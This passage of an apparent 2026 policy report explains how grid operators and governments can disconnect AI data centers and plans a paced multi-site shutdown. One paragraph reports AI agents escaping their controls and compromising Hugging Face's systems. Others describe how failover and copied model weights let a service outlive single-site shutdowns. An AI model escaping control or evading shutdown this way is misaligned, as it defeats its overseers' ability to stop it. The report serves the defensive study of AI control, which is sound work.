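The order therefore requires the second data center to disconnect fully from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes of an instruction. Utility Dive reports that this includes opening a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", a change the companies had requested. The operator can volunteer to respond within 10 minutes. The commission dismissed Crusoe's warning about hardware damage because it considered this a risk the developers had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

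Utility Dive dates the order July 23 and White & Case dates it July 24. July 23 was a Thursday, so the commissioners may have voted that day and issued the written order the next day.

The companies are not paid for disconnecting and cannot sell the same reduction to ERCOT through its paid programs. Ensign objected that this favors power plants over customers and deprives ERCOT of flexible loads that could help it in a shortage. The objection has some merit, since a grid operator would like to buy reductions from a site that can switch off in 30 minutes, but the commission rejected it.

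The conditions attach to the equipment, so they would still apply to a new owner if the data center were sold. The companies must return to the commission between three and five years after the order so it can decide whether to keep the conditions.

Shutting down within thirty minutes looks achievable, since the hurried plan for the example site meets that limit and halting more racks should take little longer. An operator that hasn't planned or practiced a shutdown could easily miss the deadline, which is presumably why the order allows for cutting power at the breaker.

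An ERCOT instruction will stop 260 MW of computing unless Ensign installs full backup capacity, in which case the computers will switch to it and keep running. The wind farm can't serve as the backup, because the order sends its output to the grid in an emergency. The wider development includes 933 MW of gas turbines that are not connected to the grid, but this phase was designed to use only the wind farm and the shared connection. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that the design "now essentially requires full backup capacity", but later told Utility Dive that this was an untested assumption.

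Politicians have so far found it easier to delay new data centers than to turn off existing ones. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection in Texas, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its review. Neither action cut power to a data center that was already running.

### Federal emergency orders for backup generators

At the national level, the main legal tool is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In an emergency such as an electricity shortage, it allows the energy secretary to require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of power will best meet the need. That wording dates from 1935. Between 2000 and October 1, 2026, the Energy Department used it for 39 events, 23 of them weather-related, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). Until 2025, the orders mostly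 required particular power plants to run or linked the Texas grid to its neighbors.

On January 22, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators with a new offer. In an emergency, he would order customers' own backup generators to run if too few power plants were available and the generators did not serve critical facilities. Seven grid operators asked for such orders during Winter Storm Fern and the cold weather that followed. The Department of Energy's order for PJM, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): PJM Interconnection (PJM) Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), applied to data centers and other large customers.

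The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which Wright signed on July 3, allows PJM to direct backup generators and batteries to operate "as a last resort" just before or during a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert. Level 3 is the highest level and means a grid operator is cutting off customers or is about to. The order covers equipment even if it can't run in step with the grid, including ordinary diesel generators.

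PJM has no switch inside a data center, but it can call on the utilities to carry out the order. The utilities would have to contact the site, whose engineers would then start the generators and move the load onto them. The order sets no deadline for the site to respond. After the emergency, the site may take the time it needs to return to the grid in an orderly way. PJM must report any use to the department within a day and list the generators involved.

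The order exempts backup generation that serves a critical need. It lists defense and homeland security sites, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, 911 call centers, water and wastewater plants, and natural gas facilities, along with "other similar facilities". This list is easy to apply to a hospital with its own generator, but harder to apply to a commercial data center that runs a hospital's records in one hall and trains an AI model in the next. The hall with the hospital's records might count as critical, but its generators may share a fuel system and controls with the rest of the building. PJM would need to know each site's tenants before an emergency, and the order doesn't require anyone to collect that information.

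### The near-use on July 2 and the months after it

PJM came close to using the authority on the evening of July 2, 2026, under an earlier Department of Energy order issued on June 30. PJM had forecast a peak of about 162,860 MW, but demand reached approximately 168,000 MW, a preliminary record. The excess of about 5,000 MW equals more than forty sites like the example. When PJM asked for an extension the next day, it told the department that conditions had nearly forced it to turn to the backup generators.

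Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, puts the data center load on its system at about 11,000 MW (*Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, 2026). If all of those data centers had switched to their own power on July 2, grid demand would have dropped by about 6.5 percent. The real reduction would have been smaller because of the exemptions and because some sites lack full backup.

PJM has kept asking for the authority. Two consecutive orders covered the week from the end of June 30 to the end of July 7, and more followed on July 14 and in September and October. According to Souder, the department had issued nine such orders for PJM in 2026 by mid-October.

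The Department of Energy has usually acted quickly. PJM applied for one order on September 1 and received it the same day. The order in force on July 2 took three days.

The October order came in mild weather, when power plants with about 61 GW of capacity were out of service, most of them for planned work. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) gives the order's term as October 13 to 16 and estimates that more than 35 GW of backup generation remains unused nationwide. PJM called on customers that it pays in advance to reduce their demand, and as of October 15 it had never ordered a data center onto backup power.

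The Department of Energy's July 14 order expired at 11:59 p.m. on July 21 without PJM having taken data centers off the grid. Eight hours later, the line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 3,800 MW to disconnect on their own.

Customers elsewhere have run their generators under these orders. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* reports that about 300 MW of backup generation ran at more than 100 organizations in Florida on February 2, an average of less than 3 MW per organization. The only users it names are grocery stores. The Congressional Research Service says the extent of actual use is unclear.

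The main public objection is air pollution. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the January orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous diesel emissions. Unlike the backup provision in Texas, Section 202(c) can override environmental limits during an emergency.

### Why these orders leave the computers running

The May and July orders concern running data centers on backup power, though news coverage can give the impression that PJM gained the power to turn them off. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) quotes PJM's request for the May order, which asked to have data centers "rely on power generated by those facilities", meaning their own backup plants. The July order goes further and "requires the operation" of the generators. Halting the servers would relieve the grid just as well,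 but the order is written to keep them powered.

Exceptions include a site whose engines fail to start and a site with backup for only part of its load, which would have to shed the rest if it left the grid completely. Running out of fuel is a smaller worry, because the orders let the engines run only during the emergency.

An order to start backup power would have no effect on computers that have none, like most of the GPUs at Fairwater in Atlanta. They would keep drawing grid power until the utility began disconnecting customers, and would stop as soon as it disconnected them. The utility would be acting under its ordinary duty to shed load, not under the backup order.

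The federal orders take a data center off the grid without stopping its work, and so do the Texas powers when the site is well equipped. Losing grid power does interrupt work at sites that chose to save money on backup. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) reports that PJM is also adding its own curtailment rules. These may make PJM less dependent on federal orders.

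### Limits set by the courts

In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down a section 202(c) order for the first time in the recent series of cases. The department had ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned retirement. The court ruled that the department can use this power only for "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response" by the department itself, and that a planned retirement did not qualify.

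The backup orders for PJM look more likely to pass that test because they last days, the grid operator asks for them, and they apply only when blackouts are close. An order to stop an AI company's computers because its model was dangerous would be much less likely to pass, since the danger would have nothing to do with the grid. Even an order to stop a site's own turbines would be new, as the Congressional Research Service found no order requiring generators to reduce their output.

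The case also shows that courts can be slow. The ruling came about 16 months after the department first ordered the plant to stay open, in May 2025. On November 13, 2026, the department issued a seventh order for the same plant (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). A judge can suspend an order much faster in an urgent case, but a data center turned off by mistake would already have lost its work by then.

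Two bills in Congress would narrow section 202(c), but neither would create legal authority to stop computing. One would limit the section to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, and the other would restrict orders that keep old power plants open.

### Proposals for a power to stop AI computing

The powers described so far exist to protect the grid or to fight fires. Some researchers also want governments to be able to stop AI computing because of what the AI might do, for example if a company lost control of a model or somebody used one for a serious attack. They argue mainly that the company may be unable or unwilling to stop the computing in time, and that a government could not build the means to stop it during the emergency.

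*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what a coordinated halt would need. Governments would have to know where the advanced chips are, so the measures include tracking chips, gathering them in a limited number of monitored data centers, and inspecting those sites. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Their proposal goes beyond cutting power because a halt could fail if someone moved untracked chips to another building.

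There is a strong case for preparing early, because even for one site it takes time to find the owner of the servers, the operator of the building and every source of power. The objection is that the same register and monitoring would give governments great control over computing in general. A government could use them against a company it disliked, or to silence a service its critics relied on.

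Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers, could help enforce AI rules, partly by restricting a customer's access. This is much more precise than cutting electricity, because the provider could stop one customer's jobs in minutes without affecting a hospital's computers in the next hall. But it depends on the provider's cooperation and doesn't work against an AI company that owns its data centers.

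In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer used for such models. The bill would mostly have left companies to decide when to use these abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses.

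Some researchers favor monitoring electricity use because it is hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes energy monitoring among the ways to detect a large undeclared data center. A government could also have the utility disconnect a site that broke the rules. The utility's staff would not need to enter the building or trust anyone inside it, and a region has far fewer utilities than data center tenants.

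Cutting only the utility feeds, though, would leave the example site's computers running for two days, with every tenant dependent on backup power. An effective order would also have to cover the generators and batteries, which would require sending people to the site or relying on its staff.

In Britain, the Energy Act 1976 allows the government to restrict or prohibit the use of electricity and fuels, including oil products and natural gas, in an emergency affecting energy supplies. In principle, that could cover a site's diesel as well as its grid power. But like section 202(c), the Act requires an energy emergency, and a danger from the AI does not by itself meet that condition.

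The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in the British Parliament in November 2025, comes closer. As introduced, it would bring larger data centers under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give directions to regulated companies for reasons of national security. A minister might be able to use such a direction to have a compromised system disconnected. The power was not written as a general one to halt AI, and a court could well be asked to decide whether it covers that use.

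A city could try something similar by making a shutdown plan and a reachable main switch conditions of a building permit. Local fire and building officials already inspect the sites, so they could check that the switch works. However, a city has little ability to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, and the operator could move the work to another city.

### Errors, shared buildings and private power plants

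A false alarm would be disruptive under any of these schemes. The shutdown in Daejeon stopped 709 government systems, and some took three months to return. Officials there could justify the decision by pointing to a fire. Evidence that an AI system is out of control would probably be less clear than a fire, and the people best able to interpret it would often work for the company under suspicion.

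Requiring a judge's approval or a second official's signature would reduce mistakes and abuse, but it would also slow a shutdown. A reasonable compromise would let an official stop the jobs immediately for a day or so and require a court to approve anything longer. Stopping jobs is easy to reverse, so doing it by mistake would cause far less harm than de-energizing the building by mistake.

Because the same building may house critical services, a shutdown should cut off no more than is needed to stop the AI. The order should go first to whoever controls the servers, then to the building's staff for particular halls, and to the utility only if both fail. Officials need a current record of which tenant is in which hall, or they would have to choose between cutting off a hospital and leaving the AI running.

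A shutdown order for a site with its own power plant needs different recipients. It may have to name the company that runs the turbines and the one that supplies the gas, and both may be separate from the AI company and its landlord. An order that named only the utility would not cut power to a site that ran entirely on its own turbines.

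## Shutting down many data centers at once

Turning off one data center may not stop the AI service running there, because the company may have the same model at several sites, and its software can send users' requests to the ones that still work. To end the service, somebody would have to stop it at every site. Doing this by cutting power could make the grid unstable if several thousand megawatts of demand disappeared at once.

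### How a service moves to another site

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, and a company can copy it like any other file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could copy it in under three minutes, and a single modern AI rack has enough memory to run it.

Failover is the automatic transfer of computing work to other machines or sites when some stop. In an online service, software called a load balancer checks every few seconds whether each site is responding, and it sends new requests elsewhere if one isn't. Users lose any answer that was in progress and have to ask again, but they may notice nothing else.

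Other sites can take over a closed data center's work only if they have enough spare capacity. Suppose a service has five equal sites, each running at 70 percent of its capacity. If one closes, the other four can take over its work by running at 87.5 percent. If two close, the remaining three would have to run at 117 percent, so some users would wait or get errors. The operator could then restrict free accounts, switch to a smaller model, or move computers from training to answering users. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* presents the ability to reassign computers in this way as one purpose of the company's newest AI sites.

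An official who had the sites turned off one by one might see no effect at first, then delays and errors. The service would end only when its last working copy stopped.

### Training jobs that span two states

Training is easier to interrupt. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber-optic cable so that both can work on a single training job. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says the GPUs depend on one another's results, so if any part of the process is slow, the rest sit idle.

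If Atlanta lost power during such a job, the GPUs in Wisconsin would soon stall while waiting for its results. Some training software would then stop until staff restarted the job. Other software could drop the missing machines, reload the latest checkpoint and continue in Wisconsin at a lower speed. Some training methods also let each site work alone and combine its results with the others only occasionally, so losing a site only slows the job. Microsoft does not say which would happen at Fairwater.

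The Wisconsin site would also draw less power from the grid while it waited. If it had the same 636 MW of IT power as Atlanta and idled at 20 to 25 percent of that, its demand would fall by about 500 MW within seconds. The local grid operator would see the drop without knowing that someone had shut down a data center in Georgia.

### How many sites matter

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull." This is true of a model's copies, since one rack in an ordinary server room could keep a model available to a few users after every large site had shut down.

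Serving millions of users or training a new model takes far more power, which is difficult to spread across many small sites. A company with 5,000 MW of IT load could fit it into eight sites the size of Fairwater Atlanta, or 50 the size of the example site. Officials could list that many sites in advance and assign a crew to each. Shutting down most of a leading company's computing would take more than one site, but it may take only a few dozen.

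That number is an estimate because the public counts by Cleanview and Occam Edge cover only projects with their own power plants, which leaves out sites like Fairwater that depend on the grid. AI companies also rent computers from cloud providers and seldom publish which buildings run their models.

A better list may come from grid regulators. According to Wharton, NERC plans to register the owner and operator of every computing site that draws at least 50 MW and connects at 100 kV or more. The register would probably include most large AI sites in North America that use the grid, but it would not show whose models run in them.

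The company itself can send a command to every site at once. OpenAI changed its emergency procedure after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and they must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The software company MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs, either for one session or for a customer's whole account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorization, wherever they were. If such measures fail or the company refuses to use them, the fallback is to cut the power.

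### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

Power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When a large load disappears, frequency and voltage rise, as they did after the Virginia transfer in July 2026. Automatic controls then reduce the plants' output, but POWER Magazine notes that generators already at their minimum cannot go any lower. If frequency or voltage rises too far, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage. If too many disconnect, supply falls short of demand, and operators may have to cut off customers.

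A small version of this happened in West Texas on December 7, 2022. A breaker failed, so a short circuit lasted much longer than usual, and equipment at hundreds of customers' sites cut its demand by about 1,560 MW in total. More of that drop came from oil and gas facilities than from computing. ERCOT (2025) reports that frequency rose to 60.235 hertz and took more than 12 minutes to recover, and power plants producing 112 MW disconnected.

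The Virginia transfer was more than twice as large as the Texas one but raised the frequency less than half as much. Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, which has many more generators to share the disturbance than the separate Texas grid. Based on these two events, losing a megawatt of load moves the frequency about six times as much in Texas as in Virginia.

Location also matters, because when data centers in one area stop, the power they were using has to flow out over transmission lines that may already be near their limits. *Engaging with Large Loads*, by the grid engineers' association ESIG, reports that ERCOT has lowered the permitted flow on some groups of lines to leave room for this. Power plants that send power out over those lines therefore sometimes have to produce less, even when no data center has stopped.

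### The largest loss each grid can absorb

The Texas grid can suddenly lose up to 3,200 MW of load without a risk of unstable frequency, according to ERCOT's *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026). In September 2025, ERCOT was still using a limit of 2,600 MW in its studies (ERCOT, 2025).

These limits depend on assumptions about what happens after the load is lost. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), engineers in an earlier study assumed that the load stayed off the grid and that batteries could help absorb 582 MW of the surplus. The first assumption is correct for a deliberate shutdown but cautious for a brief voltage dip, since a conventional UPS soon returns its load to the grid.

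ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (June 2026) identified four groups of large customers that could each take more than the 3,200 MW limit off the grid if a fault made all their equipment disconnect. This assumes each customer is drawing the full demand ERCOT approved. All four groups were drawing less than the limit at the time, but ERCOT may have to restrict them as they grow. Huang found that new transmission lines would not fix the problem in most of the cases tested, and neither would paying for equipment that responds quickly to high frequency.

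PJM's accounts of the Virginia transfer give no equivalent limit. The best guide is the event itself, from which PJM recovered in nine minutes with help from its neighbors. Wharton's data show that the flow out of PJM rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in half a minute, so most of the surplus initially went to other grids. PJM could not count on that help if the neighboring regions were shutting down data centers too.

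| Load | Size | Equivalent in example sites |
|---|---|---|
| Example site | 120 MW | 1 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, IT load only | 636 MW | 5 |
| Most that one fault may directly cut off at a new Texas project | 1,000 MW | 8 |
| ERCOT's limit for a sudden loss | 3,200 MW | 27 |
| Virginia transfer, July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | 32 |
| Shutdown worked out below | About 10,000 MW | 84 |

Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that some data centers now draw more than 1,000 MW each. Either grid should be able to withstand the loss of one such campus, though local lines might still have trouble. If three or four of the largest in Texas stopped at once, the lost load would reach ERCOT's limit.

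### A paced shutdown of 10,000 MW

Suppose officials want to turn off 10,000 MW of data centers in a region like PJM, which has about 11,000 MW of them. Turning them all off in the same second would remove more than two and a half times as much demand as the Virginia transfer did. If frequency rose in proportion, it would reach about 60.24 hertz, close to the Texas peak in 2022. The grid might withstand that, but the effect on voltage near the sites is much harder to predict. In Virginia, high voltage after the first wave of transfers set off a second wave. A cautious operator would therefore shut the data centers down in steps.

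The plan below depends on these assumptions:

- The region has 84 sites like the example, each drawing 120 MW from the grid.
- Total demand is about 100,000 MW, as it was in PJM on the morning of July 22, and the neighboring grids are operating normally.
- The sites shut down in 12 groups of seven, so each step removes 840 MW. That is less than a quarter of the Virginia transfer and below the 1,000 MW that Texas lets a single fault cut off at a new project.
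- Power plants with 40,000 MW of capacity can reduce their output by 1 percent of capacity per minute, or 400 MW per minute in total.
- Those plants have at least 10,000 MW of room above their minimum output.
- A new group starts every ten minutes, and each site follows the hurried plan, with ten crews of two.

At 400 MW per minute, the plants need just over two minutes to adjust to each step. Operators can use the rest of the ten minutes to check voltages, switch equipment to correct them, and stop if anything looks wrong. The assumed rate is plausible, since PJM's recovery from the Virginia transfer works out to about 420 MW per minute. The comparison is imperfect, though, because PJM only had to bring the imbalance within a limit and some of the load soon came back.

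| Hours:minutes from the first step | What happens | Demand removed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The first seven sites stop their jobs | About 650 MW |
| 0:10 to 1:40 | Another group starts every ten minutes | Rises by about 840 MW per step |
| 1:50 | The last group stops its jobs | About 9,500 MW |
| 2:20 | The last servers and cooling plants are off | About 10,000 MW |
| 4:40 | Crews finish testing the last sites for voltage | About 10,000 MW |

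Each group's demand falls by only about 650 MW at first, because idle computers still draw power. It falls by the remaining 190 MW or so over the next half hour, as staff shut down the servers and then the cooling.

All the computers in the region would be off in less than two and a half hours, and every site would be de-energized in less than five. For one of those hours, crews would be working at all 84 sites at once, which would take 1,680 people. With fewer people, the computers could still stop on schedule, but the electrical work would take longer.

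The total time depends mostly on how much load is removed at each step. If two groups shut down at a time, removing 1,680 MW per step, the last servers and cooling would be off after an hour and 20 minutes. In Texas, an operator would probably want smaller steps. Shutting down three sites, or 360 MW, at a time would raise the grid frequency by about 0.05 hertz per step and take five hours.

If power plants could adjust as fast as assumed and nothing else limited them, they could reduce their output by 10,000 MW in about 25 minutes. At night, many might already be too close to their minimum output for that, and PJM would have to turn some off completely. Large steam plants can take hours to restart, so PJM would need to plan which ones it could do without the next morning.

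Failover could disrupt the schedule by moving work from the first seven sites to the other 77, which would raise power demand there. The grid would then lose less load than planned in the early steps and more in the later ones. To prevent this, the companies would have to turn off failover before the first step or stop the service everywhere.

Data centers can stop their real work much sooner than they can safely cut their power use. Operators could end the real jobs at all 84 sites in the first minute, run dummy calculations in their place to keep the power steady, and then reduce the power group by group. This would stop a dangerous model almost immediately without destabilizing the grid, but only if the companies cooperated and their software still responded to commands. If the software could no longer be trusted and someone had to cut the power instead, they would have to choose between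 going slowly and accepting more risk to the grid.

### Rules against sudden departures

Regulators are writing rules to stop data centers from leaving the grid without warning during a disturbance.

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on May 4, is a Level 3 alert, NERC's most serious kind. It lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators. They had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for failing to act. NERC sent the alert because responses to an earlier one showed that most of them lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. Some of the information NERC tells them to collect would be useful in a planned shutdown, including the fastest rate, in megawatts per minute, at which each site can reduce its demand.

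Texas went further and made its requirements binding. The rule in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) took effect on August 1, 2026, and sets how long a large computing site must stay connected during a voltage dip, a requirement known as ride-through.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| 80 to 90 percent | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80 percent | 0.5 seconds |
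| 35 to 50 percent | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 percent | 0.15 seconds |

A site can draw less power during the dip, so its UPS can still protect the computers. Once the voltage recovers, the site has two seconds to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier demand. The Virginia dips of July 2024 lasted less than 0.07 seconds each, so under this rule a site would have had to stay connected through any one of them rather than switch to diesel and run on it for hours.

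A site that fails has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to produce a plan and 180 more to carry it out. If the failure poses an imminent risk, ERCOT can order the site off the grid until it proves it can comply. A site with working backup power would keep its computers on in the meantime.

Developers object to the cost and to ERCOT's authority. Jessi Goostree of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, told Webb that compliance would cost members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $60 million to $120 million for a site the size of the example. Industry groups also argued that ERCOT has no power to regulate retail customers, but the state's utility commission approved the rule 5–0.

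The rule will do little to reduce the present risk, because it exempts sites that were running or approved to connect by November 14, 2025, and some that had signed agreements by then. Huang notes that the exemption covers most existing sites and most sites planned for the near future.

National rules are at an earlier stage. On July 16 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) also requires a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that the draft still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. According to Patel, NERC sent its proposal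 to FERC in November, apparently ahead of the deadline.

These first standards cover connection requirements and technical data. PJM Inside Lines expects minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027, and Henry reports that a NERC working group has recommended the Texas rule as a starting point.

PJM has proposed limits close to those in Texas. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) lists what utilities in the region already require. Dominion wants new sites to withstand at least six attempts to reclose a line, as many as there were faults in the 2024 event. That would rule out a control scheme that moves a site to diesel after three dips.

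Ride-through rules apply when a fault disturbs the grid and a site's own equipment reacts. They do not require a company to keep its computers running indefinitely, so they do not prevent an announced shutdown. The Texas frequency rule also exempts sites that reduce demand under a utility's load-shedding program or as a paid service to the grid. An announced shutdown does need a limit on how fast demand may fall, and PJM plans to develop one in the first quarter of 2027.

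### Who would set the pace

In the PJM region, PJM would be the natural choice to schedule the steps, because it already tells power plants how much to produce. Utilities such as Dominion would watch the voltage on their own lines and could ask for a pause. Site staff would carry out each step, and the AI companies would stop the jobs and turn off failover. PJM's instructions would have to reach 84 control rooms, and the staff in some of them may never have dealt with PJM directly. In its alert, NERC addresses this by telling grid operators to set up direct communication with computing sites and send them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

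A national shutdown would involve several grid operators. ERCOT could set its own schedule because the Texas grid is largely separate from the others. Operators within the Eastern Interconnection would have to agree on a schedule because surplus power in one region flows into the next.

Sites that run entirely on their own power plants could all stop during the first step, because turning them off has no direct effect on the grid. Their turbines would still have to slow down or disconnect as the load fell.

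Sites that have both their own generators and a grid connection need more care. Suppose a 500 MW campus gets 300 MW from its turbines and 200 MW from the grid. If the computers stop and the turbines keep running, the campus goes from taking 200 MW to sending out 300 MW, so the grid has to absorb a change of 500 MW. If the turbines stop at the same rate as the computers, the change is only 200 MW. Large batteries could also soften the change by charging while the computers shut down, but crews would then have more stored energy to isolate.
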